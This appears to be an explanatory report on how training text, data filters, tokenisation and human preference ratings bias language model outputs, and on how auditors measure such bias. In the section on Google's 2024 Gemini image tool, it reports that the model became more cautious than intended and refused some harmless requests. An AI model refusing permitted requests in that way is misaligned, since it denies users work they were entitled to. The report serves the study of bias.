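# How Training Data and Human Feedback Bias the Outputs of Language Models

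## How language models learn from text and from human ratings

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train the model to make these predictions from a very large collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they use further examples and ratings to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. People wrote most of the text and many of the examples, and gave many of the ratings, so the finished model reflects who they were and what they liked. In this report, a bias is any such influence that makes the model consistently favor or disfavor a group, a place or a way of speaking.

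An answer that looks neutral can still show such a lean. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of how to test for social bias, researchers had models choose between two targets and then picked out the answers containing phrases such as "coin flip", "toss-up" or "no basis". Random choices would land on the same target about half the time. On RedditBias, a test set built from Reddit comments about social groups, one 70-billion-parameter model chose the same target in 88.5% of these supposedly random answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model did so in 50.4%, about what chance predicts.

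Statisticians separate two ways for a measurement to go wrong. Random error scatters results around the right value, while systematic error shifts them all in one direction:

$$\text{result} = \text{right value} + \text{tilt} + \text{noise}$$

Averaging over *n* independent runs reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred runs leave a tenth of it. Averaging does not reduce the bias, so asking the same model the same question many times gives a very precise estimate of a skewed answer.

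Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured how far this goes. They put exam questions to models 20 times each and looked at the questions where the majority answer was wrong. The wrong answers clustered far more than even guessing among the options would produce, and on many questions every wrong run gave the same wrong answer. Clustering was stronger in larger models. Whether more runs help depends on what they term the truth margin:

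$$\Delta = p - \kappa(1 - p)$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that are right, and κ is the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If half its wrong answers are the same, Δ is 0.40 − 0.30, or +0.10, and the right answer wins the vote with enough runs. If nine tenths are the same, Δ is −0.14, and more runs make the wrong answer more likely to win.

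Letting the model reason at length only partly fixes the problem. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept its first wrong answer after full written reasoning in 26% of cases on one exam-style test and in 62% on a set of narrative puzzles. The same arithmetic applies to social bias, but the percentages may not, because these questions had known right answers and were not about social groups.

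Outputs can vary and still be biased. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 equally likely tickets, yet the systems tested in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) repeatedly produced a small set of them. The experimenters did not check whether the providers were serving stored answers to repeated requests, so the result does not show why the same tickets recurred.

### From web text to a next-token predictor

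Pretraining starts with collecting text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from the company's own crawler, licensed collections, physical texts, chats from users who allow it, and text that other models generated. OpenAI reports the same size range for GPT-6 Astra. Text collected this way overrepresents people who write a lot online compared with people whose talk never reaches a web page, and collecting more of it does not fix that skew. Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, recounts Bender and colleagues' argument that web participation, data collection and filtering all favour views that already dominate.

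Developers then clean the collection. In the system card published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and sorting text with classifiers. A filter meant to keep good writing can also discard whole varieties of good writing.

The next step is to split the text into tokens, the model's basic units. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into one unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words become single tokens, while dialect spellings and words from smaller languages tend to stay split into several, so the vocabulary reflects the skew in word frequency.

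Now the training proper. The model reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and receives a penalty of

$$-\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average penalty. Suppose that in some collection of text, "he" follows "the surgeon said that" 80 times and "she" follows it 20 times. The average penalty is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "he" and 0.2 to "she". A real model generalises across billions of contexts and does not count one phrase, but training pushes it toward the same kind of target, which depends on how people write about surgeons. If the share of women in the profession doubled, the target would stay the same until people wrote differently.

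Language models learn how often people write something, which can differ from how often it is true. The two often match, which is why these models get so many facts right. For example, "Paris" is both the true and the usual continuation of "the capital of France is". They differ when writers leave out what is ordinary. Few people mention that a sheep is white, and the phrase "black sheep" is more common in print than black sheep are in fields. Models pick up stereotypes, outdated figures and outsiders' accounts of a place in the same way, if people repeat them often enough.

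The way the program picks a token from its probabilities can also skew the output. If it always picks the most likely token, the 80–20 split in the surgeon example becomes 100–0.

### From written examples to a reward score

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Though old, the paper is the most detailed public account of how a laboratory trains a pretrained model to follow instructions.

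OpenAI began with fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. A model trained this way picks up the writers' tone, dialect and assumptions along with their helpfulness. The choice of prompts also matters. Most came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and the early waiting list for access had started with the company's own employees. Over 96% of the data was in English.

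The next step was to collect preference data. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. These rankings reflect the tastes of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second rater would have reversed many of the judgments. But to save money, most comparisons had only one rater, so most of the data cannot show where raters would have disagreed.

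The team used those pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts this model so that the gap between two answers' scores matches the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Because the training data leaves out the raters' reasons, any feature more common in preferred answers can raise the score, even if nobody meant to reward it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this had happened with their own model, InstructGPT, which sometimes hedged on simple questions. They had told raters to reward humility, and they thought raters may therefore have favoured hedged answers, which the reward model then learned to score higher.

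In the last step, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model's weights to favour higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. A slight bias in the scoring therefore affects every answer the model gives. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but there was no significant improvement on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for stereotypes. A model can therefore become much more pleasing to its raters while keeping the stereotypes it learned from the web.

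Many developers have since adopted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, while keeping the model close to a fixed reference copy. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies had published about their post-training, found DPO in later versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The model still learns the raters' leanings, but there is no separate reward model for an auditor to test.

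Chalkidis also found that models now generate most of the data for this stage. Synthetic data passes on the leanings of the model that wrote it, even when the developer specifies a balance. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that models told to generate text matching a given demographic distribution failed to do so, which skewed the synthetic data.

### Who the raters have been

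InstructGPT's preference data came from about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and two identified as Black. One person's answer changes these percentages by about five points, and the survey is missing about half the team.

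OpenAI's selection of labellers probably narrowed the range of opinion further. Its researchers labelled a test set themselves and favoured applicants who agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text and on comparing answers. There is some evidence that this screening did not decide the main result, because a separate group hired without the test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But that group came from the same two suppliers, so the comparison does not show whether recruiting elsewhere would have changed the result. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

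Other early projects drew on different but equally narrow groups. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the 21 labellers who answered a survey were more likely to be White and American. Chalkidis records that Anthropic's first published group lived entirely in the United States and was 68% White. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a larger and broader collection of preference data from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to judge by their own opinion and not by what a company might value.

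Outsiders know much less about current commercial models than about InstructGPT. Chalkidis graded the companies' documents and found good information only in early releases of GPT, Claude and Llama, after which it dwindled or stopped. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. New questions and newly added companies may explain part of the drop, but several companies scored in both years fell steeply, including Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37.

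Documents from 2026 still give little information about who rates model answers. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a short section on crowd workers, which confirms that they select preferred answers and discusses their pay and working conditions, but doesn't give their number, countries or languages. European law now requires a public summary of training content, and enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the summary's minimum contents. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 lists preference data but doesn't describe the people who produced it. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries by AIAL, a group at Trinity College Dublin, found them often vague and incomplete.

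### Dialects and the standard variety

OpenAI asked its contractors about their gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not which variety of English they spoke. The Opus 5 summary even names Basque and Breton, but it also doesn't distinguish between varieties of the same language.

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a regional, social or ethnic community, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. The standard variety is the one that schools, publishers and government offices use. Its prestige comes from those institutions, not from better grammar. In the United States it is called Standard American English (SAE). Researchers most often compare it with African American English (AAE), which many but not all Black Americans speak. Some studies call this dialect AAVE or AAL.

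AAE has its own grammatical rules and is not SAE with mistakes. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is at work now. SAE needs an extra word such as "usually" to make this distinction. AAE speakers can also generally omit *is* where SAE speakers could shorten it, so SAE "she's tall" corresponds to AAE "she tall". But *is* can't be shortened or omitted at the end of "I know how tall she is" in either variety. If AAE speakers were making errors, they would drop it there too. Linguists have been describing these rules since the 1960s.

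The same problem occurs in other languages. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) cites a test by Heinisch in which several models mixed up regional variants of German and invented terms.

Dialect can matter at every step of training. A dialect may appear on few web pages, and the tokeniser may break up its spellings. A rater who mistakes the dialect phrase "she be working" for an error will rank that answer lower in good faith, and the reward model will treat that ranking like any other preference.

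## Separating directional bias from under- and over-representation

Before collecting outputs, an auditor has to decide what kind of bias to look for and what to compare the outputs with. But when Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology for *Language (Technology) is Power*, they found that most of the researchers had not examined what they meant by "bias". Researchers had reported three different findings as "racial bias": models' numerical representations of words placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words, programs for rating the emotion in a sentence gave a different score when only the name changed, and filters for offensive language rated tweets with features of African American English as more offensive. The tests with names are about people mentioned in a text, while the tweet test is about people who write,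 so fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other.

Blodgett and colleagues also compared each paper's stated motivation with what it measured. Thirty papers cited the risk that software might distribute jobs, credit or other goods unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce that harm. Others measured stereotypes and cited the risk that hiring software might one day pick them up. They recommend stating which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. This advice predates ChatGPT, but it matters more for a model that writes whole stories, because a story can include a group in fair numbers but portray it badly, or include too few of its members but portray them well.

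### Counting a group and scoring it

Directional bias is a difference in treatment. To measure it, the auditor writes *n* pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name, scores both outputs of each pair on the same scale, and averages the differences:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{group}} - s_i^{\text{comparison}}\right)$$

A negative *D* means the group gets lower scores. The score can be any measure the auditor chooses in advance, such as status, praise or a suggested salary. Matched guise tests use the same subtraction but compare dialects instead of named groups. Country rankings are a similar but rougher measure.

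Representation is about how often a group appears. It is the group's share of the outputs divided by its share of the reference:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{outputs}}}{p_{\text{reference}}}$$

A value below 1 is under-representation and a value above 1 is over-representation. Amplification asks whether the model has moved away from the text it learned from:

$$A = p_{\text{outputs}} - p_{\text{training}}$$

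An invented example shows how a model can under-represent a group and still portray it favorably, or do the opposite. Suppose women are 20% of engineers in some country, and an auditor asks two models for 100 stories each about an engineer, without mentioning gender. Model A writes 20 stories about women, so *R* is 1.0. The auditor then runs 50 pairs of prompts, one asking for a woman who is an engineer and the other for a man, and readers rate the character's status from 1 (takes notes at meetings) to 5 (runs the project). Women average 2 and men average 4, so *D* is −2. Model B writes only two stories about women, so *R* is 0.1. But in the paired prompts, its women average 4.6 and its men 4.0, so *D* is +0.6.

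An auditor who only counted how often women appear would pass Model A, and one who only scored how favourably they are portrayed would conclude that Model B favours women. The two models also need different remedies. Instructing Model A to include more women would not correct its bias, because it would show the added women taking notes too.

The second round of prompts states the gender and holds the rest of the prompt constant. If the auditor instead scored the 100 stories already in hand, Model B's average for women would rest on only two stories. Model A wrote enough stories about women to average, but they may differ from the men's in other ways, for example because more of them are about recent graduates.

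A sample of 100 stories also gives only a rough estimate of each model's rate. The standard error of a 20% share is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so Model A's true rate could easily be between 12% and 28%, and *R* between 0.6 and 1.4. Model B's result is more certain, because a true rate much above 7% would rarely produce only two women in 100 stories.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, ran both kinds of test on versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The models wrote 9,600 short narratives about workers whose gender the prompt stated and another 9,600 about workers whose gender it left out. When the prompt left gender out, the models wrote about women more often than US labour statistics predict in all but the most male-dominated of 15 occupations. When the prompt stated gender,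 an automatic classifier scored how favourably each narrative portrayed the worker. In the pretrained version, women scored slightly higher than men, by 0.2 standard deviations. Post-training lowered the scores of both, but women's by less.

Women rank ahead of men on these two measures, but the odds that a character was a woman were more than a thousand times higher for secretaries than for carpenters. A total for all occupations hides this kind of pattern, which other researchers have found in many models.

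In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for 75 story openings about each of 106 occupations. Women led at least 80% of the stories in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. The researchers then ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared that ranking with one from US labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how masculine each job seemed. They used Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the statistics. Tau was 0.72 for the ratings and 0.62 for the statistics with Google's Gemma 2 27B, and 0.57 and 0.54 with GPT-4o. The models had therefore raised the share of women in nearly every occupation while keeping the occupations in roughly the same order from most male to most female.

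*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects by plotting each occupation as a point, with a group's share in the labour statistics on one axis and its share in the outputs on the other, and fitting a line on a log-odds scale. The height of the line at a typical occupation shows whether the group is generally too common or too rare in the outputs. The slope shows how the model changes the differences between occupations. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates them, so that jobs with many women get even more and jobs with few get even fewer.

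They applied this to over 1.5 million worker profiles generated by four models, covering 41 US occupations. On average, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the labour statistics and that of Black workers 9 points below, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above and that of Asian workers 12 above. Over-representation was uneven across occupations. For example, nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic. The models also mostly gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. If 60% of the people in a job are women and a model generates only women, each profile is plausible, but the collection overstates the share of women by 40 percentage points.

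The way an auditor identifies a group can also distort the count. Gadhia and colleagues found that 15.9% of their narratives with a stated gender used the first person and contained no gendered pronouns, so counting "he" and "she" would have missed them. Chen and colleagues instead used characters' first names, a method that was 98.8% accurate in a hand check of 3,000 stories but would not work for unnamed characters such as "the rabbit".

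### Choosing a reference

Model A's 20 women in 100 stories looked fair because the comparison was with the workforce. Suppose that women are only 12% of the engineers in its training text. The same count now supports three different verdicts:

| Reference | Women in the reference | *R* | Verdict on 20 women in 100 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics | 20% | 1.0 | Fair share |
| Training text | 12% | 1.7 | Over-represented, with *A* = +8 points |
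| Equal shares | 50% | 0.4 | Under-represented |

The same thing happens with real outputs. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) reports a test in which a model called FitBERT filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. On average, the model amplified bias by about 14 percentage points relative to equal use of "he" and "she", and by about 4 points relative to how often each pronoun appears with each occupation in Wikipedia, part of its training text. Relative to US labour statistics, the figure was −13 points, which would make the model less biased than the workforce. Even so, the model used "he" too much overall. This widened the gap between men and women in some occupations and narrowed it in others, but the average hid both effects.

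Labour statistics are the natural choice if people will use the outputs as a picture of the real world, for instance when a company generates imaginary customers to test a product. They come from outside the model and anyone can check them, but they also record the results of past discrimination. Van der Linden and colleagues call them a descriptive baseline and, like Gadhia and colleagues, warn against treating them as an ideal. The statistics can also be a poor fit. A story set nowhere in particular has no national workforce to compare it with, and Gadhia and colleagues had to match "scientist" to a broad category covering the life, physical and social sciences. The US figures they used also divide workers only into men and women.

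Training data is the right reference for finding out what the model itself has added. If the data already contains few women engineers, the cause lies at least partly in the text, and adjusting how the model picks its words will not remove it. However, a model that matches skewed data gets a perfect score on this comparison. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma, the public collection used to train the first OLMo models, for 220 occupations. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were generally rarer than in US labour statistics. The comparison also requires access to the training data, which rules out most commercial models.

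A baseline of equal shares requires no data and makes sense when no fact could determine the right answer, as with the sex of a fictional talking rabbit. It works less well for groups of very different sizes, and the auditor has to decide how many groups to count. When Wang and Russakovsky added "they" as a third pronoun, FitBERT's figure fell from 14 points to 9, although its outputs had not changed.

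The choice of reference therefore depends on what people will use the outputs for. Auditors can report several references side by side, but they should name the main one before they see the counts, because choosing it afterwards would let them reach almost any verdict.

### Female characters in stories about talking animals

For fiction, another possible reference is what people write when they get the same prompt. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) used this reference in *Neutrality Bites*, a study that the University of Washington (2026) publicised in August 2026. They had six leading models of late 2025 write up to three sentences to continue a story that began with an animal saying it must go somewhere and broke off at "Upon arriving". The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. They ran each combination 50 times at each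 of two or three randomness settings per model, producing 23,800 stories. The prompt did not mention children, but the researchers chose the animals and places from a survey of 300 popular children's books.

They classified the animals by pronoun, using software to identify which pronouns referred to the main character, and checked the software's results against 200 stories they had labelled by hand. Of the 23,800 animals, 9,673 were male and 513 were female. In the remaining 57% of stories, the model wrote "it" or just repeated the animal's name. Only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

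For comparison, 1,327 people had completed nearly the same story for *The Pudding*, a data journalism site. They made 13.4% of the animals female, against 2.2% for the models, and from this Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely to create a female character. But the people wrote only about the river, where the models produced slightly more females than elsewhere. A comparison limited to river stories changes the picture somewhat:

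| Stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

In the river stories, the shift to "it" made female characters about four fifths rarer than in the human stories, and male characters about a fifth rarer. Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording amplifies male bias. That is right for the animals that have a gender, where the male share rises from 75% to 92%, but male characters were still rarer overall than in the human stories. The human figures also don't come from a sample of the general public, because *The Pudding* recruited its own readers and offered them a chance to win merchandise.

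The models differed widely. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o made 40% male. OLMo 3 avoided gender in 85% of its stories. Mistral Medium wrote nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest female share, at 3.8%, and was the only model to make each of the seven animals female at least once. Changing the randomness made little difference, so users could not have fixed the problem that way.

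Walsh told the University of Washington that AI companies may be using neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. She called this a hypothesis because most of the models are proprietary and the team could test them only from outside. The differences between two models from one company fit her hypothesis, but different training text could also have caused them.

Finkley and colleagues measured how often female animals appear, but their counts don't show how the stories treat those animals. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) comes closer to a directional test. It compares 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for "a daughter" or "a son" from otherwise matching prompts. Stories for sons used more language of agency (acting and achieving) and less language of communion (caring and belonging). The prompts specify the listener's gender, so the result concerns the kinds of stories models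 produce for girls and boys, regardless of who the hero is.

### Google's overcorrection in 2024

Developers who find that a group is under-represented in their counts may simply raise its number. In February 2024 Google launched a feature in its Gemini app for generating pictures of people, but had to switch it off within three weeks. Van der Linden and colleagues recall that some of the images showed people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

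In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the feature's failures. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to share one ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not describe how Google did the tuning, so outsiders cannot tell which step went wrong.

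The first cause is using the wrong reference for some requests. Variety is a sensible aim for "someone walking a dog", which does not specify what the person looks like. But "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies the person's race, and the historical record determines how soldiers of a particular army and period should look. Google's tuning aimed for variety in these cases too. An audit that tested only open-ended requests would have shown a healthy range of people and missed the failure.

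A count would also have missed the refusals, because a refused request produces no picture to classify. Auditors need to record refusals by group as a separate result. They need to take the same care with neutral answers, because the share of female animals in the river stories is 2.8% with neutral answers included and 8% without them.

Something similar may explain the many women in Chen and colleagues' stories. They suggest that developers overcorrected an old imbalance. To test this, they gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, an older model without the later stages of training, and 82% of its main characters were men. This is only weak evidence of overcorrection, because GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and pretraining text.

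### When a model exaggerates its training data

A model can be more skewed than the data it learned from. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first widely used measure of this, using programs that label photographs. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but 16% of the cooks in the labels that the trained program gave to new photographs.

One reason is the effect that turned the 80–20 split for surgeons into 100–0. The program has to give its best guess for every picture, so it labels every blurred figure at a stove "woman."

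For each activity or object *o* and gender *g*, Zhao and colleagues calculate a bias score from the number of times *c* that the two occur together:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

The measure averages the change from training data to predictions over the pairs whose training score is above an equal share, which is one half for two genders. The mean increase was 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. For activities that were already at least 70% one gender in the training data, it was 7.2 points.

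Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in this measure. One is that it uses one half as the dividing line even when the groups differ in size. In the dataset used for objects, men were about 71% of the people overall but 56% of those pictured with ovens. Ovens were therefore associated with women, but the formula links them with men because 56% is more than half. The trained model labelled even fewer of the people pictured with ovens as men. This strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the formula scored it as a reduction in bias.

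The measure also mixes two possible causes. The share of men among people with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%, which could happen because the program sees a man and guesses that there is a keyboard, or because it sees a keyboard and guesses that the person is a man. Wang and Russakovsky separate these by comparing guesses (marked with a hat) with the correct labels, where *T* is the object and *A* is the person's gender:

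$$\Delta_{A \to T} = P(\hat{T} \mid A) - P(T \mid A) \qquad \Delta_{T \to A} = P(\hat{A} \mid T) - P(A \mid T)$$

The program found keyboards less often than it should have in pictures of men, but it guessed "man" for 78% of pictures with keyboards, when the correct figure was 70%. The fault was in how it guessed gender, so retraining it to recognise keyboards better would not have fixed the problem. Wang and Russakovsky call their measure "directional" because it separates errors in the objects predicted for each gender from errors in the gender predicted for each object. They do not use the word to mean a lean for or against a group.

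Their most awkward finding for earlier work concerns the cut-off for labelling a picture as showing a man. The program labelled 75.6% of the pictures this way, when the true figure was 71.2%. Once they moved the cut-off so that the totals matched, average amplification on Zhao and colleagues' measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Nearly all of the amplification had come from guessing "man" too often in general. Auditors of stories can do the equivalent by checking the overall gender balance before they interpret any single occupation.

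A system can have low amplification and still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky also examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, yet its false alarms were very unevenly distributed between the two racial groups they compared. The labels for such software typically come from arrest records, which can themselves be biased, and a program that reproduces the labels accurately will also reproduce that bias.

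Even a well-built measure can mislead if the prompts do not resemble the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed this with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions and whose training images and captions are public. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those it generated. The plain subtraction gives −15 points, which reads like a decrease although the imbalance grew. To avoid this, Seshadri and colleagues measure the distance from an even split, with *G* as the percentage of women in generated images and *T* the percentage in training images:

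$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

For engineers that is 40 − 25, or +15 points. Across 62 occupations the average was 12.6.

People tend to mention gender in captions when it is unexpected. The training captions included it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A test prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't specify gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that don't either. The model had learned the gender balance of the images with such captions, where women were 10% of the engineers, exactly their share in the generated pictures.

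Excluding captions that stated a gender cut the average amplification from 12.6 points to 8.7. Also choosing captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 4.4. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, the average fell to 0.7 points. That figure understates the amplification because many of the captions specified a gender. For the captions that did not, the average was 2.1 points. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from differences between the training captions and the prompts, though two of the four prompts still showed significant amplification after both corrections.

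The same problem can arise with text. Thaler and colleagues found that OLMo's pretrained version wrote about women slightly less often than its training data did, while the post-trained versions wrote about them more. For the training data, they counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned an occupation, which would include phrases like "female engineer", where the writer chose to specify gender. They gave the pretrained model neutral, unfinished sentences to continue, such as "On a typical day, the engineer". Some of the small gap between the training data and the pretrained model could therefore come from wording, as it did with the pictures. The post-trained versions got questions instead, so the difference between them and the pretrained model may come partly from the prompts as well as the training.

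## Checking which writing the training data leaves out

Filters discard most of the web pages that developers collect. Before anyone trains a model, an auditor can study this loss by comparing estimates of what the collection contains before and after each filter.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what was left out of C4, a collection made from one month of Common Crawl and used for Google's T5 model. They recommend documenting where the pages come from, what they contain and what the filters removed. The removed text is the hardest for outsiders to examine because developers rarely publish it. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 at several stages of filtering and released the results. The month's crawl held 1.1 billion pages identified as English. Rules against fragments, placeholder text and similar text cut that to 395 million, and a list of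 banned words cut it to 365 million.

### Estimating origin, variety and topic

Few web pages state who wrote them or where, so auditors rely on indirect signs, such as the location of the computer that hosts the page. Dodge and colleagues found that the United States hosted 51% of the pages in a sample from C4, and that Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Many sites rent space on foreign computers, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap.

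Web addresses are another sign of a document's region. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used endings such as ".uk" and country codes elsewhere in the address to label documents by region, but could label only 26% of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public collections. Even among the labels they rated most reliable, 41% matched the region declared in the page's code, and 22% matched the host's location.

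Sorting documents by web address made British English the largest combination of language and region, with 1.33 billion documents. But Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six other collections, and the American forms were more common in all six. In C4, 75% of the spellings were American. The likely explanation is that British sites often use ".uk", while American sites mostly use ".com", which doesn't identify a country. An auditor who relied only on addresses would wrongly conclude that the data contained more British than American English.

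For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted places, occupations and topics from what site owners wrote about themselves. They could assign a country to 63% of the sites, while web address endings would have covered about 10%. In a hand check, the country a page mentioned most often was correct for 79% of the sites with a country label.

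A filter can remove a region's pages because of their topic rather than their language. In *AboutMe*, 29% of Eastern Asian sites belonged to a single group about products and equipment, which most filters score low. An auditor who ignored topic would count all the resulting removals as regional bias.

Sampling can also create false gaps. An early version of FineWeb-CLaR used a sample with about one fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to have too little material on every cultural topic. Al Ghussin and colleagues found enough on all of them when they used the full collection.

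### How removal rates change the shares

Suppose a raw collection has 100,000 pages, 95% in a standard variety and 5% in a dialect. A first filter removes 6% of the standard pages and 42% of the dialect pages. A second filter removes 90% of the remaining standard pages and 95% of the remaining dialect pages.

| Stage | Standard pages | Dialect pages | Dialect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
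| After the first filter | 89,300 | 2,900 | 3.1% |
| After the second filter | 8,930 | 145 | 1.6% |

The first filter removes 7.8% of all pages, which looks harmless because the total mostly reflects the majority. The second filter's removal rates look similar, yet it keeps one standard page in ten and only one dialect page in twenty. It therefore does more damage to the dialect's share than the first. What matters is the ratio of the rates at which pages survive:

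$$\frac{\text{dialect}}{\text{standard}}\text{ after} = \frac{\text{dialect}}{\text{standard}}\text{ before} \times \frac{\text{dialect survival rate}}{\text{standard survival rate}}$$

These ratios multiply from one filter to the next, so several mild filters can do as much damage as one severe one.

### Blocklists of banned words

The simplest filter deletes every page that contains a word from a list. C4's creators used a list compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs, but also the word "sex".

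Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort pages by dialect and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English, 32% in what they call Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished collection. The disparity was unintended. Some words on the list are slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves, and the filter deletes pages containing them regardless of who wrote them.

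The blocklist also removed a lot of harmless text. In a sample of deleted pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were mostly sexual, and others were about medicine, law or politics. The list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a banned word.

Still, AAE would have been rare in C4 even without the blocklist. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count and found AAE in 0.11% of pages without the blocklist, or about one page in 900, and 0.07% with it. Their page counts imply that the blocklist removed 37% of AAE pages, close to the original 42%. The blocklist also changed the mix of AAE features. Omitting *is*, as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much less common afterward.

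*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the same list and three other filters on newer web text. Among sentences that at least one of the four flagged, the list flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. It flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates show which groups the list affects most, but not what share of all writing about them it would remove.

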